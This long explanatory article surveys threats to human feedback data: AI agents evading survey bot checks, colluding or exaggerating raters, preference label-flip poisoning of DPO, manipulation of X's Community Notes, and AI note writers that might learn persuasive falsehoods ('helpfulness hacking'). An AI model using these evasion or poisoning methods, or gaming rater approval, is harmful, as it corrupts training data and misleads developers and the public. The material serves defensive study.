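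In 2025, the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI program that completed whole surveys by itself. It passed 99.8% of attention checks, according to 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys*. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* points out that researchers designed these checks to catch inattentive people. A language model rarely misreads an instruction, so it can pass them.

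Westwood showed that automated respondents could work, but not how common they were. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object in *Reply to Westwood* that completing one survey is much easier than keeping up a believable account for months on a website that monitors its members. They also complain that nobody could check the central result because Westwood withheld his code. The journal that published Westwood's study rejected the reply. One of the reply's authors works for Prolific and another used to advise the company.

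Prolific also paid for a study of how common the problem is. The study flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but around 16% of 400 responses from MTurk, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* Older scripted programs probably wrote many of the flagged answers, because these were mostly poor and the chatbots the researchers tested did better than people. Westwood objected that outsiders could not test Prolific's detection tool.

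The best measurement so far comes from *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, by Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (October 2026). They tried 12 detection tests on AI agents and on 211 people surveyed in person, and kept the five that flagged many agents but few people. They then ran the survey on seven platforms, with 76 to 205 respondents on each.

| Source of respondents | Failed at least one of the five tests |
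|---|---|
| People surveyed in person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 19.6% |
| MTurk, through CloudResearch | 41.0% |

Prolific respondents failed the tests at a rate not significantly different from that of people surveyed in person. If the tests catch every AI agent and wrongly flag 2.4% of people, about 40% of the MTurk respondents were agents. The true share may be lower, because someone at home can fail a test by pasting text or looking up an answer. MTurk stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

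One agent escaped detection completely. Its designer knew all the tests and refined it against them. The agent took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 per survey, while participants earned $1, so Zhang, Walatka and colleagues conclude that such agents cannot make money. But a manipulator who wants to change the result may be willing to lose about $5 per response.

People can also evade screening without AI. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes a trade in MTurk worker accounts on Facebook. It quotes a researcher, Litman, who found that many apparent bots were people abroad who spoke little English and wanted the money.

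All these measurements come from surveys and writing tasks, so the rates in preference labelling may differ. If seven independent raters are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right 97% of the time. If three of them copy the same chatbot, which is also right 80% of the time, the figure falls to 88%, because each chatbot mistake adds three wrong votes. If the chatbot is right 95% of the time, the figure returns to 97%. Copying from a good model may therefore do no harm to factual labels, but a developer who pays for human preferences gets the model's output instead.

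Developers can make copying harder by blocking paste, asking for spoken answers or watching people work over a video call, though video raises privacy concerns. Rilla and colleagues recommend combining several measures because each has gaps. They also note that asking people not to use AI helps somewhat and takes almost no effort.

### Estimating accuracy from the votes alone

A developer with few gold labels can still estimate how reliable each rater is by looking at how the votes fit together. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the standard method in 1979, for medical records in which several doctors had noted different answers from the same patient. In a simplified version for yes-or-no questions, it has four steps:

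1. Guess the label of every item, usually by majority vote.
2. Estimate each rater's accuracy as the share of items on which the rater agrees with the guessed labels.
3. Guess the labels again, giving each vote a weight based on the rater's estimated accuracy.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the labels stop changing.

If a is a rater's estimated accuracy, the weight is

weight = ln(a / (1 − a))

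A rater with 90% accuracy has a weight of 2.20 and can outvote five raters with 60% accuracy, who each have a weight of 0.41. Someone who guesses has a weight of 0. Someone who is right only 20% of the time has a weight of −1.39, so their "yes" counts as evidence for "no". The full method keeps a probability for each label instead of rounding it to yes or no. It also estimates separate error rates for each kind of item, because a rater might catch nearly all harmful answers but often flag harmless ones.

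The method can even turn hostile raters to use. Suppose three honest raters are each independently right 80% of the time, and two colluding raters always give the wrong label. With many items, the rounds go as follows:

| Labels after | Labels that are right | Honest raters' estimated accuracy | Colluders' estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 51% | 71% | 49% |
| First reweighting | 90% | 84% | 10% |
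| Second reweighting | 99% | 81% | 1% |
| Third reweighting | 100% | 80% | 0% |

A majority vote is hardly better than guessing here, but after three rounds every label is right. Once the developer knows that two people are always wrong, those two people's votes reveal the correct label.

With four colluders instead of two, the method fails completely. The colluders outvote the three honest raters on every item, so all the starting labels are wrong. The colluders agree with these labels 100% of the time and the honest raters only 20%. The method then gives the colluders' votes unlimited weight and counts the honest raters' votes against the answers they chose. The process stops after one round, with the labels still wrong and the colluders given a perfect score.

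Collecting more items would not help, because two opposite explanations fit the votes equally well:

| | If the method's labels are right | If they are all wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Colluders' accuracy | 100% | 0% |
| Honest raters' accuracy | 20% | 80% |

Both explanations predict the same votes. Starting from the majority assumes that most raters are honest, which is false here. The method can fail in a similar way when honest raters share a mistake, because it treats their correlated errors as evidence of accuracy.

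### What test questions add, and how colluders get past them

Test questions supply the missing information. Suppose 20 of the 200 items are test questions, and the colluders get none of them right while each honest rater gets about 16 right. If the developer uses these scores as the starting accuracies, the colluders' votes count from the beginning as evidence against the labels they chose, and every final label is correct. Dismissing the colluders would work less well, because the majority of the remaining three raters is right 90% of the time.

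Adding the gold labels to the pool is not enough. If the developer fixes the labels of the 20 test questions but sets the initial labels of the other 180 items by majority vote, the colluders agree with 180 of the 200 labels (90%), and the honest raters agree with 26%. The colluders' votes still decide the other 180 labels, which all stay wrong.

Colluders who can recognise the test questions can answer them correctly and lie about everything else. They pass with high scores, which gives the developer a false reason to trust them. This is most likely when a developer uses the same questions for months or takes them from a public dataset.

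Colluding raters can pass test questions without recognising them if they lie about only one topic. Suppose that topic accounts for 5% of the items and the colluders answer everything else correctly. A random set of 20 test questions contains one question on the topic on average, and none 36% of the time. A colluder who gets one question wrong still scores 95%, better than most honest raters.

A developer can write extra test questions on topics that somebody might want to influence, and replace them often. It can also have experts check a sample of items chosen after the raters have finished, so raters cannot recognise those items as tests. If the experts check 20 items from the targeted topic, they will find that the colluders got all 20 wrong.

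### Raters without a stable opinion

Many preference judgements have no gold label, so developers can only look for signs that the ratings are meaningful. Ghafouri and colleagues checked whether people rated very similar items similarly, using two public datasets with scores from 0 to 100. They counted a pair as inconsistent if its two ratings differed by at least 15 points, which was true of 20% of the pairs in one dataset and 36% in the other.

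One annotator saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times, and rated it 10, 50 and 100. Another gave harm ratings of 100 and 0 to two versions of the same request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which someone gave the same exchange clearly different scores. They judged that in 57% of these, the content offered no plausible basis for a stable preference. In another 32%, people seemed to have formed an opinion on the spot, and may have focused on a different aspect of the answer the second time.

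The less consistent annotators were also more lenient about harm, and shared leniency doesn't cancel out the way random noise tends to. This helps to explain why removing the most inconsistent annotators flipped 18.6% of the majority verdicts. The 13-point figure in the first section is the gap between the average harm ratings of the more and less consistent halves, so removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half that.

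The stricter verdicts weren't necessarily correct, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering produces better reward models. They found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency, so developers would struggle to screen for it when recruiting raters. The inconsistency also persisted among people who passed attention checks. Repeating some items would reveal it, but filtering on consistency alone could favour colluders and automated raters, who may give the same answer every time.

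### Raters who exaggerate

Raters with strong and stable opinions can also cause trouble if they care how the trained model will behave. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study raters who misreport their preferences to pull the model towards what they want. A training method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting, whatever the other raters report.

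Ordinary methods of training on ratings are not strategyproof, meaning that a rater can sometimes get a result they prefer by misreporting their views. In one example, the first of two raters cares only about detail and the second only about warmth. Answer A has half a point of each, while answer B has three quarters of a point of detail and no warmth. Training picks the answer with the higher total value, which is A if both raters report honestly. The first rater prefers B and so has a reason to misreport.

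| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| First rater's true value | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Second rater's true value | 0.50 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | **1.00** | 0.75 |
| First rater's value when pretending to dislike warmth | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total with the pretence | 0.50 | **0.75** |

By pretending to dislike warmth, the first rater gets answer B and gains a quarter of a point, while the second rater loses half a point. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, a single dishonest rater can eliminate almost all of the benefit to the group.

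Without further assumptions, any strategyproof method with k raters can end up delivering no more than 1/k of the best possible total value. The proof builds on a 1970s theorem by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite: if a voting rule can produce at least three different outcomes and nobody can gain by voting dishonestly, one voter must be deciding everything. Suppose one of ten raters decides, and values one answer at 1 and another at 0.99, while the other nine value the first at 0 and the second at 1. The rule picks the first answer, for a total of 1, when the second would have given 9.99.

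Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this result by assuming that training can adjust each feature of an answer, such as warmth, independently of the others. Their method estimates how much each rater values each feature and takes the median instead of the average. Suppose five raters value warmth at −2, −1, −1, 1 and 1. The average is −0.4, so training should make the model less warm. If one of the raters who value it at 1 claims 10 instead, the average rises to 1.4 and the model becomes warmer. The median stays at −1, so the rater gains nothing by exaggerating, and pretending to dislike warmth could only make the result worse for them.

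The real method has to estimate these values from a limited number of comparisons, so it is only approximately strategyproof. The possible gain from lying shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons per rater, if those comparisons cover enough different kinds of answer. To allow for estimation errors, the method also assumes the least favourable values that fit the data. Leaving out constants and the coverage of the data, the loss compared with the best possible model is at most about

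√(d/k) + k × √(d/n)

Here d is the number of features, k the number of raters and n the number of comparisons per rater. Adding raters lowers the first term but raises the second. If the number of raters doubles, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep the second term the same, so the developer needs eight times as many comparisons in total. When all raters want the same thing, the first term disappears, but the bound still contains the extra factor of k.

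The median also doesn't reflect how much people care. If three raters value warmth at −1 and two value it at 5, the median is −1 but the average is 1.4, so the group doesn't get a warmer model even though it would benefit overall. The same would happen with 3,000 raters at −1 and 2,000 at 5. The first term implies that this loss fades as raters join, which is true only if the median and the average are close in the population. The guarantee against lying also covers only one rater acting alone, so if four of seven raters collude, they control the median.

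### Random and targeted label flips

Someone who can alter the finished dataset does not need to influence the raters. They can flip a label so that the rejected answer becomes the preferred one, which reverses what the model learns from that pair.

If flips happen at random and the developer knows how often, a correction exists. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) developed one for direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Training normally minimises a loss, a number that is high when the model's predictions disagree with the labels. If f is the share of flipped labels, the correction replaces it with

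[(1 − f) × loss for the recorded label − f × loss for the opposite label] / (1 − 2f)

The corrected loss, averaged over random label flips, equals the loss on the original labels. Suppose 80% of people prefer balanced answers to advertising, and 10% of labels flip at random. The recorded share is then 74%, and the correction recovers the original share as (74 − 10)/(100 − 20) = 80%.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 comparisons concern one company, and an attacker flips exactly those 100 labels. The overall flip rate is still 10%.

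| Comparisons | True share preferring balance | Recorded share | After the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 about other subjects | 80% | 80% | 87.5% |
| 100 about the company | 80% | 20% | 12.5% |

The correction makes both figures worse because it assumes that every label was equally likely to flip. It therefore treats the attacker's labels as mostly genuine and strengthens them.

How many flips would an attacker need? Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, derived a minimum for DPO with a simple type of model, which scores answers by adding up fixed features. In such a model, flipping a given label always pushes training by the same amount in the same direction. If g is the total push needed to reach the attacker's goal and m is the most that any one flip can contribute, then

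flips needed ≥ g / m

If g is 300 and m is 0.2, the attacker needs at least 1,500 flips. The push from the honest labels grows with the dataset, so doubling the amount of similar data roughly doubles this minimum. The attacker may need many more flips, because the available pairs may not push in the right direction, and some goals are impossible to reach within a given number of flips. A developer therefore cannot use the minimum to estimate how many flips an attack would take.

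The same three researchers propose a defence in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026). The defence calculates how much flipping each pair's label could shift training, which depends on the two answers and not on the recorded label. It then removes the K pairs with the largest possible effect, without trying to identify flipped labels. A softer version keeps these pairs but gives them less weight.

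With N pairs in total, if at most K labels are flipped and δ is the largest possible effect among the remaining pairs, the surviving flips can shift the average push by at most

K × δ / (N − K)

Suppose an attacker may have flipped 500 of the 10,000 pairs in a dataset. If the 500 most influential pairs each have an effect of 1, flipping them all would shift the average push by 0.05. If the other pairs have effects of at most 0.4, removing those 500 reduces the largest shift an attacker could cause to 0.021. However, removing 500 mostly honest pairs also changes the training, by up to 0.07 under the general formula. The guarantee alone therefore doesn't show that trimming is worthwhile.

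Yang, Xu and Lai flipped 30% of the labels in 160,000 training pairs from a public dataset. They describe this as a severe stress test, not an estimate of real attacks. They measured how far each resulting model's preferences were from those of a model trained on the original labels, with 0 meaning no difference.

| Flipped labels | Method | Distance from the clean model |
|---|---|---|
| The most influential pairs | Ordinary DPO | 0.155 |
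| | Softer version | 0.064 |
| | Trimming | 0.018 |
| Pairs chosen to reach a particular goal | DPO held closer to its starting point | 0.130 |
| | The same, with the softer version | 0.123 |
| | The same, with trimming | 0.118 |

Trimming removed almost all of the damage when the attacker flipped exactly the pairs that trimming discards. It reduced the distance by only 9% against an attacker with a particular goal. When the researchers flipped a smaller share of labels, the information lost through trimming sometimes did more harm than the attack. The developer also has to choose K without knowing how many labels are false. The guarantee no longer holds if K is too low, while setting it too high discards more honest labels than necessary.

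## Community Notes: counting agreement between raters who usually disagree

Disputed claims about politics or health rarely have gold labels to check raters against. The social network X (formerly Twitter) instead looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. Its system, Community Notes, began in January 2021 as Birdwatch. Volunteers write short notes that correct a post or add context, usually with a source. Other volunteers rate each note as Helpful, Somewhat Helpful or Not Helpful, and X shows the note to everyone only if raters with different viewpoints support it. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have introduced or tested similar systems.

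Since September 2025, AI programs have also been allowed to write notes, but only people rate them. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report that one program wrote 52% of the notes that reached Helpful status in June 2026. The program's developers train it on contributors' past ratings, so Community Notes now resembles RLHF with volunteers as the raters.

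### Why a note needs support from both camps

X's published formula predicts the rating that user u will give to note n, counting Helpful as 1, Somewhat Helpful as 0.5 and Not Helpful as 0:

predicted rating = μ + h_u + i_n + f_u × g_n

Here μ is the overall mean. The rater term h_u is high for people who approve of most notes, and the note term i_n is high for notes that appeal to most people. The last term, the product of a rater factor and a note factor, represents shared viewpoint. The program chooses all these values to fit the existing ratings, without labels for raters' politics, so people who tend to like the same notes get similar factors. In practice, negative factors correspond to left-leaning raters and positive ones to right-leaning raters (Li and Bakker, 2026, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*).

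The verdict depends mainly on the note term, the support that leniency and shared viewpoint do not explain. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the threshold for display as 0.4. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) states that the note factor must also lie between −0.5 and 0.5, which excludes strongly partisan notes.

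Suppose that left-leaning raters have a factor of −1 and right-leaning raters a factor of 1, that everyone is equally lenient, and that μ is 0.3. Two notes each receive 20 ratings:

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning raters who chose Helpful | 15 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Right-leaning raters who chose Helpful | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Average rating | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Midpoint between the two camps' averages | 0.6 | 0.8 |
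| Note factor | −0.4 | 0 |
| Note term (midpoint minus μ) | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Verdict | Not displayed | Displayed |

A simple average would give the notes the same score. The formula attributes part of note A's support to its left-leaning slant. A thousand more left-leaning supporters would not change its note term, because the average among left-leaning raters is already 1.

Sometimes only one camp has rated a note. The ratings then fit a note with broad appeal as well as they fit a partisan one, and a penalty built into the formula settles the matter. The program tries to keep all its values close to zero, and Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, point out that it penalises note terms five times as heavily as factors:

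penalty for a note = 0.15 × i_n² + 0.03 × g_n²

If 15 left-leaning raters choose Helpful and nobody else votes, the note term and the viewpoint product must add up to 0.7 to match the ratings. The split with the smallest penalty puts five sixths of that in the viewpoint product and one sixth in the note term, so the note term is only 0.12.

### Impostors and vetoes

Colluding raters can get note A displayed if they look like members of the other camp. Two left-leaning accounts could copy right-leaning votes on other notes until their own factors were close to 1, and then rate note A as Helpful. Three of seven apparently right-leaning raters would then support it, and its note term would rise to 0.41. This takes time, and the colluders have to vote for many notes they dislike.

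Raters can block a note without pretending to hold different views. If two right-leaning colluders rate note B as Not Helpful, its support in their camp falls to four of seven and its note term falls to 0.39. X would not display it, although 16 of its 22 raters (73%) found it helpful. Right-leaning raters could also block the note by not voting. If none of the five had voted, the note term would be about 0.08, and there would be no false votes to detect.

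Popular notes attract far more raters, so each colluder matters less than in this example. But the rule still gives each camp something close to a veto, since that is how it makes it harder for one camp to push a note through. A manipulator can benefit even from delaying a note. Alimohammadi and colleagues cite research in which posts received about 50% fewer reposts if a note appeared within 12 hours, but less than 10% fewer if it took about 48 hours.

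### Accurate notes that few people see

The notes seem to be mostly accurate. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study in the medical journal *JAMA*, by Matthew Allen and others, which found that 97% of the notes it examined about COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. But the study covered a single topic with plenty of authoritative sources, and it predates AI-written notes.

The bigger problem is that X never displays many good notes. X displayed only 10% of the 437,396 notes in the data that Chuai and colleagues analysed. Truong and colleagues cite a finding that X never showed users the accurate note on 74% of misleading posts that had one. DiResta, in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, describes a rumour from June 2026 that spread through 29 posts with about 25 million views. Volunteers wrote 60 notes on these posts, and 51 debunked the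 rumour with sources such as the county's official results, but none of the 60 reached Helpful status.

In the first section's terms, X seems to have a low false positive rate but also accepts few of the right answers. A strict rule tends to produce both, even if nobody manipulates the votes.

### Simulated saboteurs

Truong and colleagues tested X's own code on simulated notes because nobody knows the true quality of every real note. They gave each simulated note a true helpfulness and a true slant, then ran the code on ratings from simulated people. The code worked well when 2,000 raters each rated all 2,000 notes. It failed to publish 1.3% of the helpful notes, and 7.0% of the notes it published were unhelpful.

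Real raters see only a few of the notes, so the main simulations spread 1.8 million ratings across 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters as unevenly as on X. In these simulations, the code left roughly 40% or more of the helpful notes unpublished in most conditions, even with honest raters. It rarely published more than 20% of the unhelpful notes, but when the notes were highly polarised, almost 80% of those it published were unhelpful. With unpolarised, honest raters, most mistakes involved borderline notes, and the published notes were on average only about 1% less helpful than the ones that deserved publication.

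Truong and colleagues then added saboteurs who voted against helpful notes:

| What the saboteurs did | Share of all raters | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Voted against every helpful note | About 12% | No helpful note was published |
| Voted against helpful notes with one slant | About 20% | No helpful note with that slant was published, and other notes were unaffected |
| The same, with polarised or biased honest raters | As low as 5% | 90% of the targeted notes stayed unpublished |

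X tries to filter out saboteurs by ignoring raters who match the final verdict less than two thirds of the time. The filter removed most saboteurs when they were rare, but it stopped working when they made up more than about 12% of raters, because by then they had changed the verdicts used to assess them. Methods that estimate each rater's accuracy from the votes alone fail in the same way when colluders outvote honest raters.

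The percentages are hard to apply to X. Truong and colleagues used public data covering 1.15 million raters, and 5% of them would be about 58,000 people. Suppressing one side's notes across the whole site would take that many, but removing a single note only requires outweighing the people who rate it. The simulated saboteurs also knew exactly which notes were helpful, whereas real ones would have to guess. Truong and colleagues did not test impostors, so we don't know how many it would take to get a bad note published.

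### Signs of manipulation in real votes

Some people have openly tried to remove notes. Columbia Journalism Review's *Get Noted* (2025) describes Shadow of Ezra, a Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers. In March 2025 its owner posted on X that Jacqueline Kennedy had used "vitamin B" as a code word for methamphetamine. A note disputing this reached Helpful status in about three hours. The channel then asked its subscribers to rate the note as not helpful, and after about 24 hours the note lost its status. The reporters found at least twenty other such appeals by this channel and another.

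Notes often disappear without any known campaign, so the timing is only suggestive. Chuai and colleagues found that 30.2% of the 43,782 displayed notes in their data later lost their Helpful status. To find out why, they compared ratings from the four hours before a note first appeared with ratings from the four hours after. The number of ratings rose by 90% for notes that later disappeared and by 17% for those that stayed. People who usually agreed with the note's author became more supportive, and people who usually disagreed became more negative. The second group cast only 7.9% of the ratings in those eight hours.

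Chuai and colleagues then reran X's formula without the opponents' votes, and scores rose most for the notes that had disappeared. They conclude that polarised voting explains the disappearances more than poor quality does. The rerun is weaker evidence than it seems, because removing a note's most likely critics would also raise the score of a bad note. The researchers acknowledge that their data cannot separate individual bias, partisan disagreement and organised manipulation.

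X's rules may also change how honest people vote. In September 2022 the site introduced a score for how often a contributor's ratings matched the final verdicts, and newcomers now need a minimum score before they can write notes. Alimohammadi and colleagues reconstructed raters' factors before and after this change. The smaller camp's share of raters fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and its members' factors moved closer to zero. Among 1,202 people active in both periods, the correlation between their ratings and the ratings their viewpoint predicted fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

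Alimohammadi and colleagues believe that raters in the minority began to vote with the majority to protect their scores. If so, some of the agreement between camps that X measures is not real. Raters who had joined before the change shifted more than newcomers, which fits this explanation. But Elon Musk bought Twitter that October, and notes began to appear under posts on the main site soon afterwards, so the score may not be the only cause of the shift.

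One proposal is to give more weight to raters whose votes the formula predicts well, whether or not they agree with the majority. This improved predictions of held-out ratings. But predictable raters are not necessarily accurate, since someone who always votes along party lines is also very predictable.

### X's defences

X delays showing a note so that more people have time to rate it. According to X's documentation, updated in March 2025, a note that qualifies for display waits at least 30 minutes. The wait can last up to 180 minutes if a separate model predicts that the note will lose its status. The model checks for sudden bursts of ratings, among other signs. The delay makes a quick campaign to manipulate ratings less effective, but it also gives a false post more time to spread without a note.

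Another rule gives a note Not Helpful status if at least three raters from each camp have voted and both camps' average ratings are low. One hostile camp can therefore keep a note off the site, but it cannot use this rule to have the note declared unhelpful.

In May 2025, X also extended its checks for raters and writers who work together. In a statement quoted by Social Media Today, the company said that when it detects unusual correlations in ratings, it stops those ratings from helping a note reach Helpful status. Social Media Today took this to mean that X would count coordinated votes in either direction as one person's. But X's statement covers only votes in a note's favor, and the Telegram channels were trying to vote notes down. X did not respond when the Columbia Journalism Review asked for comment about the channels.

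Meta faces the same difficulty on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about content, warned that such a system assumes raters are independent and vote in good faith. It advised Meta not to introduce notes in countries where networks have repeatedly coordinated large numbers of accounts to deceive people. Meta stresses in *Community Notes*, a page updated in September 2026, that its users decide what gets written and rated. This may reassure people who distrust Meta, but it does not protect the ratings if some users collude.

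### The proposal to let AI write and people judge

In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, three members of X's Community Notes team and several academics set out the plan for AI writers (Li, De and colleagues, 2025). They argued that people trust notes because of who rates them, not who writes them, so AI programs could write notes alongside people as long as only people rated them.

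They also proposed training the writers on the ratings, a method they call reinforcement learning from community feedback. A reward model would predict how different kinds of people would rate a draft. The developer would calculate the draft's expected note term from these predictions and train the writer to raise it. The writer would have to please both camps, whereas in ordinary RLHF it can earn a high reward by pleasing the largest group of raters.

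Li and colleagues warned that such a writer might learn "helpfulness hacking", which means writing notes that are persuasive and seem neutral but are wrong. Agreement between camps offers little protection against this, because the formula discounts mistakes that only one camp makes, and a polished paragraph with an impressive source might mislead both. A false note that convinces 80% of left-leaning and 80% of right-leaning raters gets a note term of 0.5, the same as note B.

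They also worried that AI writers might produce more notes than volunteers could rate, drive human writers away, or settle on a bland style that offends nobody. To help raters find errors, they suggested having one AI system criticise a note while another defends it.

### What raters made of AI-written notes

Li and Bakker tested their own AI note writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. It used one model to search for evidence and another to write the notes, which X labelled as AI-generated. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people.

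X displayed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones. But the human notes were usually written first and received a median of 51 ratings, against 22 for the AI notes. The penalty in X's formula holds down the scores of notes with few ratings. Individual ratings favoured the AI notes: on the scale from 0 to 1, neutral and left-leaning raters scored them about 0.1 higher than human notes, while right-leaning raters scored the two almost equally. When the same person rated both kinds of note on a post, 71% of the comparisons were ties, and the AI note scored higher in 54% of the rest.

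Raters could also tick reasons for their verdicts:

| Reason | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Good sources | 58.2% | 51.2% |
| Unbiased language | 48.3% | 45.5% |
| Argumentative or biased | 15.4% | 22.3% |
| Note not needed | 36.6% | 25.7% |
| Incorrect | 24.0% | 22.6% |

The first two rows are shares of favourable ratings and the others are shares of critical ones, with "Somewhat Helpful" counted as both. Critics called AI notes incorrect about as often as human notes, so the AI seems to have gained its advantage from its sources and tone. Good sources are a sound reason to trust a note, and the outlets the AI cited had better ratings for factual reporting. But Li and Bakker did not check whether the notes were true, and a persuasive false note could earn the same ticks for sources and tone.

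R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* covers 31,464 AI notes from September 2025 to March 2026. X displayed 18.0% of them, compared with 8.9% of human notes. The comparison favors the AI writers because X offers them posts that users have already flagged as doubtful, while people can write a note on any post.

The figures so far give little support to two of the warnings. Human volunteers kept writing about 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month, so AI had not driven them away by March. AI notes also needed fewer ratings for each note displayed, about 304 compared with 908 for human notes.

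### A writer built to win approval

The program that wrote 52% of Helpful notes in June 2026 is X's own, the Community Writer. Miller and colleagues, who built it, describe how it uses raters' approval at almost every step:

1. A model picks posts on which a note is likely to be rated Helpful.
2. Two writing models research the post and draft up to three notes each. One of them has had extra training on what people found helpful in the past.
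3. Another model scores the drafts for qualities that raters reward, and the program keeps the best draft from each writer.
4. Further models reject drafts that raters would probably dislike. One of them compares the draft with screenshots of its sources if the post contains images or video.
5. Once people start voting, the program deletes notes that seem unlikely to succeed, sometimes after only three ratings.

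X also limits how many notes an AI writer may submit, and the limit depends on

hit rate = (Helpful notes − Not Helpful notes) / all notes with a verdict or at least 10 ratings

A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and a rate of 20% allows 500. This limit protects volunteers from having to rate too many bad notes. The Community Writer produced 41% of all proposed notes while using only 22% of the ratings. But the limit also gives every developer a strong reason to train models to win approval. Choosing the best of several drafts can have a similar effect to training. Hahm and colleagues found that it spread a bias raters had never asked for.

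Miller and colleagues reply that people still have the final say, since an AI-written note needs the same support from raters who usually disagree as any other note. They add that AI and human writers complement each other. Of the posts with a Helpful note, 42% had notes only from AI and 30% only from people. Daily Helpful notes rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026.

These results don't show whether the AI notes are accurate. Miller and colleagues measured approval, speed, views and the number of ratings used. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026), which studies AI drafts revised in response to people's comments, also uses the note term to measure helpfulness. These measures cannot distinguish accurate notes from persuasive false ones. X publishes the text of all notes, so outside experts could check a random sample of the AI-written ones that reached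 Helpful status.

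## Debates between AI systems before lay judges

Li and colleagues suggested that one AI system could criticise a Community Note while another defends it. This is a form of debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed as a general method in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge who may know less than either of them decides which is right. A developer can train the systems to win.

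Debate depends on the premise that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. Suppose a model claims that a 5,000-line program has no security flaws. A lay judge can't check every line, but an opponent can point to one and explain how an attacker would use it, so the judge has to understand only that line. If judges get such disputes right, debaters trained to win will learn to tell the truth. Otherwise, an opponent can win just as easily by calling a harmless line a flaw.

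Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one adviser argues for an assigned answer that is right half the time. A judge who always believes the adviser is therefore right 50% of the time. Consultancy represents ordinary RLHF, where raters see only the model's own argument.

### Early experiments with a hidden text

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) and *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), the debaters could read a story that was hidden from the judges. In both experiments, human judges did better with debate than with consultancy.

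Because the text was hidden from the judges, debate had an advantage: each debater could reveal passages that the other had left out. Khan and colleagues found that wrong verdicts in consultancies mostly occurred because judges failed to get the key evidence out of the consultant. In debates, the usual reason was that the debater with the right answer had chosen poor quotations. Michael and colleagues compare debate with court procedure, where investigators who consider only one side can miss important evidence. They also note that American prosecutors often have more resources than the defence, which distorts the outcome. Debates between two copies of the same model do not have this imbalance.

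Debate helps judges less when no text is hidden from them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier tests with AI judges in which debate did not consistently beat asking the judge the question directly.

### Three experiments with lay judges

Three later experiments tested lay judges on other kinds of questions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) used claims about COVID-19, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block particles less well than surgical masks. They recruited 34 judges with mainstream views on the disease and 34 who were sceptics. Judges could question the debaters or the consultant, and a session took about 11 minutes.

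Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well. They arranged for about half of the participants to start with a false belief about the subject, for example that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. Participants in the debate groups read a written exchange in which each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) used debates about detective stories. In one story, a school's star quarterback disappears, and the debaters argue over whether he staged his disappearance or his mother is responsible. Judges had not read the story and relied on the facts the debaters presented. In most debates, one side also used a rhetorical trick.

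| | Rahman and colleagues | Carro and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 68, with several claims each | 507, with one question each | 369, with one debate each |
| Accuracy before and after debate | 63.2% → 70.1% | 41.3% → 57.6% | About 52% after, not measured before |
| Accuracy before and after consultancy | 61.4% → 60.0% | 51.3% → 48.8% | Not tested |
| Other main results | Of judges who began right and heard a wrong consultant, 49.3% stayed right | 65.3% accuracy with confidence-weighted voting, no further gain from discussion | Tricks moved verdicts by 8.6 points, and 30% of judges identified the side using them |

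### How a single adviser misleads people who began right

Rahman and colleagues' overall figure for consultancy barely changes, from 61.4% to 60.0%, because two large effects nearly cancel out. The next table shows how often judges ended with the right answer, with the number of sessions in brackets.

| | Judge began right | Judge began wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Consultant argued for the right answer | 89.6% (135) | 74.7% (83) |
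| Consultant argued for the wrong answer | 49.3% (140) | 18.9% (90) |

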